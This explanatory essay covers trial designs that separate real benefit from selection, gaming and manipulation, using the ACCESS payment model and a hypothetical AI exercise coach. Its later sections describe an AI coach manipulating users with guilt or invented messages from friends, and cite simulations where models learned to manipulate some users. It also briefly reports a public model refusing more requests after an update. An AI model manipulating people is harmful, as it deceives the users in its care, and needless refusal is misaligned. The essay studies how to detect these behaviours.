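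The first row shows a different problem. Someone who starts at 126 only has to stay below 130, which usually requires no improvement. If a company enrolled a group like the one in this example and changed nothing, about 40% would meet the blood pressure target using single readings, or 36% using three-day averages. Most of them would meet it by ending the year below 130 rather than by a large fall. If everyone met their other targets, the company would earn between 72% and 80% of the full fee.

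### Choosing patients and readings

A company could do even better by choosing its patients. With single readings, the hardest starting point in the example is 145. Someone there has to fall 15 points to reach 130 and has a 13% chance of doing so untreated, compared with 39% for someone at 132. Measuring improvement from each patient's own starting point still leaves some patients easier than others, but CMS argues that it reduces the incentive to avoid people far from the ideal level. That is right for someone at 170, who would otherwise have to fall by more than 40 points.

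CMS pays the lower, later-year fee for new patients who already meet all their targets, which makes them less attractive to companies. In the two heart and kidney tracks, however, a company can charge the full first-year fee for such patients if another clinician refers them. A company could therefore profit by seeking referrals of patients whose blood pressure is already under control.

The fee is also the same for easy and difficult patients within a track. *Assessing ACCESS*, by the US health policy consultancy McDermott+, lists features that worry providers, including flat payments that don't adjust for how ill patients are. A company can benefit from this without rejecting anyone by advertising to people who like gadgets, who may well be healthier than people who rarely use a phone.

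Companies also have some choice about when to measure. During the first 60 days, a company could take several sets of blood pressure readings and submit the highest as the starting point. It can submit the final figure at any time from 90 days before the end of the year to 60 days after it, and a connected cuff can take readings on each of those 150 days.

For example, a man might start at 152 and need to reach 137. Suppose his true average is now 143, so he has improved but hasn't met the target. If his three-reading averages vary around 143 with a standard deviation of 6, each has a 16% chance of being 137 or lower. If the company takes six separate sets of readings and submits the lowest average, it has about a 65% chance of qualifying.

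CMS originally wanted final measurements at the end of the year, even from patients who had met their targets earlier, to check that improvements lasted. Under the current rules, a patient who reaches the target within the last 90 days still counts as a success if the blood pressure rises again afterwards. CMS will use later readings to monitor companies, and it can demand the logs from the cuffs and recover money for figures a company can't support. That should deter invented readings, but a real reading from an unusually good day would pass an audit. It would be safer to choose a two-week period in advance and average every reading from it.

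### The case for simple targets

A fairer formula would pay only for improvement beyond what similar people achieve without the company. CMS will use a comparison group to evaluate ACCESS as a whole, but the results won't affect what any one company earns. In the first year, CMS randomly turns away about one in ten people who try to join. They keep their normal Medicare care but can't enrol for 12 months, and CMS will compare their costs, use of care and health with those of the people it lets join. According to CMS's *ACCESS Technical Frequently Asked Questions*, the government could then expand ACCESS if it improves care without raising costs, or cuts costs without harming care.

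Basing each company's payment on a comparison between the applicants it accepted and those turned away would make its income depend heavily on luck. Suppose 1,000 people apply to one company and CMS turns away 100 of them. If about half of each group would reach the targets, the difference between the groups has a margin of error of roughly 10 percentage points. A company that helped an extra 8% of its patients reach the targets might appear to have helped nobody, or to have helped twice as many. The problem would be worse for smaller companies.

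A bigger control group would make the estimate more precise, but more people would have to wait for a service that might help them. Someone would also have to measure the control group's blood pressure and cholesterol, and that cost matters when the whole fee is only a few hundred dollars. Companies would have to wait for the comparison as well as for their own patients' results. With a fixed target, they know from the start what they have to achieve, and a small start-up can estimate what it will earn.

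Complex contracts also have drawbacks. In an opinion article, *VBC Risk Is Outpacing Provider Readiness, CMS Must Act*, Barr (2026) argues that earlier programmes that paid for results had a mixed record partly because they demanded more than clinics were ready to do. Many clinics lack the systems to measure and manage their performance. A formula that required every clinic to understand control groups and statistical adjustments might drive more of them away.

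These arguments support a simple target, but it doesn't have to be 50%. If 40% of patients would succeed without any help, a company that raises this to 50% has helped 10 in every 100, yet it earns the same fee as one that helps 30. CMS plans to raise the threshold as companies spend longer in the model, but it will stay at 50% for every company until the end of 2027. If CMS can measure what share of the comparison group reaches the same targets, it could set later thresholds above that rate. Companies would still have a single number to aim for, and CMS would pay less for improvements that would have happened anyway.

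## Tests that separate benefit from selection, gaming and manipulation

The comparison group that CMS plans for ACCESS should remove selection and regression to the mean from its estimate of the programme's overall effect. It won't show whether a company picked its readings from good days, or whether a patient took her pills because of a false message from an app. A payer needs other tests for those, most of which can run inside the same trial.

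| Explanation for a good result | Test and how to run it | What the test can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Selection: joiners were already healthier | Offer the programme at random and compare everyone offered it with a control group that lasts as long as the follow-up | How it would affect people who turn it down |
| A bigger reward attracts different people | Randomize the advertised reward, then raise it at random for some of those who join | How joiners differ from people who never join |
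| Regression to the mean | Recruit the control group with the same entry reading | Which individuals really improved |
| Gaming or altered recording | Measure both groups with a device that earns nobody anything | Whether the real extra activity improves health |
| A brief effect | Keep measuring both groups after switching the system off | Whether a longer programme would last better |
| A real effect too small to matter | Measure health directly, and decide beforehand how big a gain is worthwhile | Benefits that take longer than the trial |
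| Manipulation by hidden methods | Explain the methods to a random half of users and see whether the effect survives | Whether a method that survives is acceptable |
| Manipulation in the messages | Read a random sample and check the facts | Whether the messages changed anyone's behaviour |
| Manipulation of what people want | After switch-off, explain the methods and ask users and controls whether they approve | Whether the system produced the approval |

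### An AI coach offered to 5,000 people

Suppose 10,000 of an insurer's customers agree to share step counts from their phones, and the insurer offers a random half of them an AI coach for six months. Of those 5,000, 40% join. By the sixth month, joiners average 8,000 steps a day, non-joiners 6,500, and the 5,000 customers not offered the coach 7,000.

The coach's maker could truthfully report that its users walk 1,500 steps a day more than non-users. The insurer can do better:

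average of everyone offered the coach = 0.4 × 8,000 + 0.6 × 6,500 = 7,100

offer effect = 7,100 − 7,000 = 100

participation effect = 100 ÷ 0.4 = 250

selection = 1,500 − 250 = 1,250

Without the coach, joiners would have averaged 7,750 steps. Five-sixths of the gap has nothing to do with the coach.

Even with 10,000 people, an effect of 100 steps is hard to measure. If step counts vary between people with a standard deviation of 3,500, the standard error of the offer effect is 3,500 × √(2 ÷ 5,000), or 70, and the 95% interval runs from −37 to 237. The insurer can narrow the interval by collecting step counts before the trial. If these correlate at 0.8 with later counts, adjusting for them cuts the standard error to 42 and narrows the interval to 18 to 182.

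That result passes the usual significance test (p = 0.017). It would fail the stricter threshold of 0.005 that *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends for new claims about AI. The paper recommends this threshold partly because false positives set bad precedents in a young field. The insurer would need about 11,700 people in each group to have an 80% chance of meeting it.

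### Randomizing the reward twice

The offer trial measures selection at one level of reward. An insurer that pays joiners £5 a month might also want to know what would happen at £20. Comparing joiners under the two schemes would mix the effect of the extra money with the effect of a change in who joins.

In *Observing Unobservables*, Karlan and Zinman (2009) separated the same two effects for loans. A South African lender wrote to 57,533 former customers, offering each a randomly chosen interest rate, and 5,028 applied. Loan officers assessed the applicants without knowing what would come next. After a customer chose the size and length of the loan, software revealed the rate they would actually pay, which in 41% of cases was lower than the rate in the letter. Finally, a random 47% learned that they would keep the low rate on new loans for a year if they repaid on time.

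Some borrowers had therefore applied at the same high rate but paid different rates, so any difference in their defaults comes from the rate they paid. Others had applied at different rates but paid the same low one, so any difference in their defaults comes from whom each letter attracted. Karlan and Zinman found strong evidence that borrowers' incentives affected repayment, accounting for perhaps 13 to 21% of defaults. They found weaker evidence that different advertised rates attracted different kinds of borrowers.

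The method works only if the second rate is a surprise. It seems to have been, since the decision to apply was unrelated to the rate revealed later and no approved applicant turned down the loan.

For the coach, the insurer could advertise £5 a month to some customers and £20 to others, then raise the reward to £20 for a random half of those who joined for £5. The results might look like this:

| Advertised reward | Reward paid | Joiners' average steps |
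|---|---|---|
| £5 | £5 | 7,900 |
| £5 | £20 | 8,050 |
| £20 | £20 | 7,700 |

The first two groups joined on the same terms, so the extra £15 added 150 steps. The last two got the same money, so the 350-step difference between them came from who joined. The larger advertised reward brought in less active people, which may be what the insurer wants. If the insurer had compared only the ordinary £5 and £20 schemes, it would have concluded that paying more made people walk 200 fewer steps.

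Some people may join for £20 because they expect the money to make them exercise. Karlan and Zinman point out that their design can't separate this kind of selection from differences that existed regardless of the reward. The surprise also has to favour the customer, because few ethics committees would let an insurer promise £20 and pay £5. Even a pleasant surprise stops working once customers expect it.

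### How the verdict on the coach changes

Phones counted the 250 extra steps, and joiners may have started carrying their phones more often. So the insurer posts a sealed tracker to everyone in both groups for a week in the sixth month, as Finkelstein and colleagues did in Singapore. It does this again three months after switching the coach off. Nurses measure everyone's blood pressure at the end of the coaching. The table gives invented results with 95% intervals, assuming nobody drops out.

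| Measurement | Offer effect | Participation effect |
|---|---|---|
| Phone steps, sixth month | +100 (18 to 182) | +250 (45 to 455) |
| Sealed tracker, sixth month | +60 (−22 to 142) | +150 (−55 to 355) |
| Sealed tracker, three months after switch-off | +20 (−62 to 102) | +50 (−155 to 255) |
| Systolic blood pressure, sixth month | −0.1 (−0.5 to 0.3) | −0.25 (−1.3 to 0.8) |

With the sealed tracker, the estimate falls to 150 steps, and chance could explain all of it. The trial gives firmer evidence that the phones exaggerate the offer effect, because each person has a phone count and a tracker count for the same week, and comparing the two cancels most of the random variation. The exaggeration is 40 steps, or about 100 per joiner. The interval for the 40-step estimate runs from 1 to 79 if the difference between a person's two counts has a standard deviation of 1,000. Deliberate cheating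 and a new habit of carrying the phone would both produce this result. The insurer should also compare how long each group wore the sealed trackers, because wear time differed between groups in the Singapore trial.

Most of the remaining gain seems to disappear once the coaching stops, although the intervals are too wide to be sure. This matters more for an expensive coach, which needs to leave people with a habit, than for one that costs pennies a month and can stay on for years. Comparing the groups after the coaching stops can also reveal harm. According to the AI trial guidelines, loss of skill and over-reliance may appear only when people lose the tool. Someone who has let an app plan every walk, for example, might then walk less than if she had never used it.

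The blood pressure result rules out an average fall of more than about 1.3 points among people who joined. An insurer that had decided beforehand to pay only for a fall of at least 2 points could reject the coach on this evidence, but the result is not precise enough to show whether there was a fall of half a point.

The insurer's initial figure of 1,500 extra steps has fallen to a possible 150, probably short-lived, with no detectable change in blood pressure. The extra measurements could also have raised the estimate of the coach's benefit. If the coach had persuaded people to swim, which they would do without their phones, blood pressure might have fallen by more than the step counts suggested.

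### Disclosure, inspection and endorsement

None of these measurements shows how the coach persuaded people. To test whether it depends on hidden influence, the insurer could wait until 2,000 people have joined, then tell a random 1,000 of them exactly how the coach tries out appeals to guilt, pride and competition and repeats whichever ones got them to walk more. If disclosure wipes out the effect, the coach probably relied on people not knowing this. The comparison has to include anyone who quits after reading the explanation.

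This test needs many participants. With 1,000 people in each half and the same adjustment for earlier step counts, the insurer would have about a three in four chance of detecting a change if disclosure eliminated a 250-step effect, but only about a one in four chance if disclosure halved it.

An effect that survives disclosure may still come from manipulation. Rahman and colleagues cite research in which personalized AI messages still outperformed generic ones after people learned about the personalization. Someone who knows that an app uses guilt can still feel guilty. A smaller effect after disclosure doesn't prove manipulation either, because a long explanation might put people off. The wording of the disclosure also matters, since "We personalize your messages" reveals much less than "we made up the message from your friend".

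Made-up messages are easier to find by reading what the coach sends. At one message a day for 180 days, 2,000 users get 360,000 messages. If inspectors read 300 at random and find nothing false, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% are false, which still allows for up to 3,600 false messages. They should also sample by user, since the models in Williams and colleagues' simulations learned to manipulate only a small minority. They also need the coach's records, because a message about a disappointed friend looks harmless unless they can check whether the friend said anything.

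A company can do much of this inspection before release by looking for lies in simulated conversations. Akbulut and colleagues argue that testers can reliably observe a model's behaviour this way, but that simulations and fixed benchmarks reveal little about whether an attempt at manipulation would succeed, because that depends on how a real person responds.

The test of informed endorsement comes last. Three months after switch-off, the insurer shows people in both groups the same account of the methods, with real examples, and asks whether they approve of a coach influencing them in this way. Suppose 75% of joiners and 43% of non-joiners say yes. Across everyone offered the coach, that is about 56%. In the control group, 50% approve. The same arithmetic as before gives:

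participation effect on approval = (56 − 50) ÷ 0.4 = 15 percentage points

About 60% of joiners would therefore have approved without using the coach, and using it accounts for the other 15 points. Users may have found the messages less annoying than they sound, or the coach may have changed their standards. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations. The 60% is the safer figure because the coach could not have influenced it. If hardly any controls had approved and nearly all users did, the insurer should worry about how six months with the coach had changed them.

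### What people would pay to keep it

People can say they approve of a programme without giving anything up, so economists often prefer to see what they will give up for it. Allcott and Kessler (2019), in *The Welfare Effects of Nudges*, did this with home energy reports, letters that compare a household's energy use with its neighbours'. According to J-PAL's *The Welfare Effects of Behavioral Energy Conservation in the United States*, the utility sent letters for one winter and then asked households to make a series of choices, such as between four more letters with a $9 cheque and a $10 cheque with no letters. Anyone who chose the letters in that case valued them at $1 or more. Households could also give up money to avoid the letters. They then received cheques or letters according to their answers, which gave them a reason to answer honestly.

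On average, people would pay about $2.80 for another year of letters, but 34% didn't want them even for free. Reminding people that the letters compared them with their neighbours lowered the average they would pay by $0.69, perhaps because they disliked the scrutiny.

A standard evaluation counts the energy saved and the cost of the letters, but leaves out the discomfort of a colder home, the time spent adjusting thermostats and the guilt. Allcott and Kessler estimated these burdens from the gap between what people saved on energy and what they would pay for the letters, and valued them at about $2.10 per household. After subtracting them, the programme was worth $0.77 per household to society. Ignoring them would have given $2.87, or 3.7 times as much. The estimate depends on the details of the calculation, since Allcott and Kessler's 2016 draft gave a gain of $0.49 and an overstatement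 by a factor of six.

Averages can also hide large losses. Butera, Metcalfe and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring the Welfare Effects of Shame and Pride*, put a money value on how people feel when others can see how well they did. In experiments on exercise and charitable behaviour, public recognition got people to do more, but high performers gained from it while low performers lost. *Replication Report*, a later check of the data, reproduced the results of the study's real-effort experiment. If the AI coach has a leaderboard, an average willingness to pay of zero for it could mean that nobody cares about it or that half the users love it and half dread it.

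The insurer could offer joiners a choice between £10 without the coach and £8 with another month of it. But their choices are a trustworthy measure of benefit only if the coach hasn't changed what they want. Allcott and Kessler accept people's valuations as a measure of their welfare because the households had already experienced the letters. That is reasonable for a few letters about gas, but a coach that adapts every day to keep people walking might create the demand that the survey measures. A man who never cared about unbroken streaks in January may pay £4 in July to protect his, because he wants relief from a worry the coach gave him. Similarly, a smoker's willingness to pay for the next packet may reflect a craving that smoking created.

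Bernheim, Kim and Taubinsky (2024) argue that people's choices are a poor guide to their welfare when choosing itself causes guilt, pride or anxiety. Someone might keep the coach because cancelling feels like giving up on her health, even if having it makes her no happier.

Asking joiners again later what they would pay helps a little. If they offer an average of £4 for another month when asked on the last day of coaching, and £1 when asked three months later, the coach may have had an influence over them that has since worn off. They may also have forgotten how useful it was. The insurer can ask controls the same question, but they know less about the coach because they have never tried it. The insurer can have more confidence if all these answers support the same conclusion.

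### When the model changes and the controls have chatbots

An AI model, unlike a pill, may change during a trial. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 experts who had run or were running studies of how language models affect people's performance. One, working on a cybersecurity study, found that a public model refused requests more often after an update, and the team could no longer get the earlier version.

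In the insurer's trial, the coach might have added 400 steps a day in the first three months and 100 after an update. The six-month average would be 250, which describes neither version. Paskov and colleagues think such a comparison can still be fair if everyone gets the update at the same time, but it then measures a changing service instead of a fixed product. If some users get the update first, the trial mixes two treatments. The experts suggest that developers guarantee a fixed version for the length of a study, but the insurer may then have good evidence about a coach that is no longer on sale. It could instead give the update to a random half of users and measure its effect.

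A coaching system that learns from all its users treats the last person to join differently from the first, even if nobody updates the code.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models, notes that people in a control group may use commercial AI tools after hours or come across AI in an ordinary web search. Suppose 10% of the insurer's control group use a chatbot that works as well as the coach, and in the group offered the coach, only the 40% who joined use anything similar. The offer then raised the share of people with an AI coach by 30 percentage points, not 40, so the effect per extra user is 100 ÷ 0.3, or about 333 steps. But an insurer deciding whether to buy this coach needs to know what it adds to the free tools its customers already have, and the original offer effect of 100 steps measures that.

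Some trialists try to stop control participants from using AI by blocking websites or lending restricted laptops. Nobody can do this to 5,000 people's phones for six months. A more practical idea from the interviews is an "amnesty" at the end, when participants can admit what they used without losing any payment. The insurer should keep those who confess in its main analysis, since dropping them would reintroduce selection.

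People who depend on AI may also refuse to take part. METR (2026), a research group that tests AI systems, paid 57 software developers to record how long their tasks took and randomly assigned whether they could use AI for each one. Between 30% and 50% of them said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI, and a growing share of developers didn't want to take part at all. METR concluded that its estimate was unreliable and probably too low. The people who like AI health advice most may likewise stay out of a trial that could leave them without it. *Cyborg evals*, a forum post that discusses METR's problem, proposes comparing people who use the next generation of AI with people who use the current one. Nobody would have to give up AI, but the comparison can't show whether either version is better than no AI.

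People also know whether they have a coach. Some users will try harder because they expect it to work, and disappointed controls may give up or try to prove they can manage without it. The AI trial guidelines recommend giving controls an identical app with the AI features turned off. This comparison isolates what the AI adds, which the trial of Twin Health's system couldn't do, but it doesn't measure the whole effect of offering the app. An insurer that wants to measure both needs three groups: one with the full app, one with the AI turned off, and one with no app.

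A short trial can overstate or understate a coach's long-term effects. Enthusiasm for a new coach may fade after a month, as the benefit of Google's messages seemed to, while a habit or a dependence on the app takes longer to form. Six months of coaching and three months of follow-up would detect some of these changes, but would be too short to detect a change in diabetes risk.

### Cost, consent and withholding the coach

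At £30 each, sealed trackers for 10,000 people would cost £300,000. Measuring only 1,000 people from each group would cut this to £60,000, but the insurer could then reliably detect exaggerated recording only if the exaggeration added about 310 steps per joiner, three times the amount in the example. It would be better to buy 2,000 trackers and reuse them by posting them to five batches of people in turn, with both groups in every batch. Even the full £300,000 is small compared with the cost of a national launch, which would be £2 million a month if 400,000 customers joined and a coach cost £5 a month per user.

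Everyone, including the controls, has to agree to the measurements before being randomly assigned to get the offer or not. Under the guidelines, researchers should tell people that AI is involved and that their interactions will be logged, check that they have understood, and avoid pre-ticked boxes. The disclosure test needs more care because half of the joiners don't get the full account at first. The insurer can tell everybody at the start that the coach will try to influence how much they exercise and that a detailed explanation will follow. Real deception needs approval from an ethics board and a proper debriefing. Akbulut and colleagues ended their experiments with a video, written information and a compulsory quiz to make sure participants understood what had happened. If inspectors find a coach inventing messages from friends, the company should stop the messages rather than run a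 trial to measure their effect on step counts.

Keeping a useful coach from 5,000 people is harder to justify. But while nobody knows whether the coach works, the control group may not be missing anything, provided they keep their normal medical care. If the insurer can't supply everyone at once, a lottery is at least as fair as first come, first served. One expert told Paskov and colleagues that companies often release products in stages, and that researchers could get experimental evidence cheaply by working with them on the order of release.

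The guidelines also suggest giving controls access after the study, but controls who get the coach can no longer be used to measure its later effects. The insurer could offer it to 4,000 of the 5,000 controls after nine months and ask the other 1,000, chosen at random, to wait for two years. With only 1,000 controls left, it could reliably detect only an effect of about 500 steps or more per joiner. It should also set a rule in advance for ending the wait early if the coach clearly helps, and have an independent committee apply that rule.
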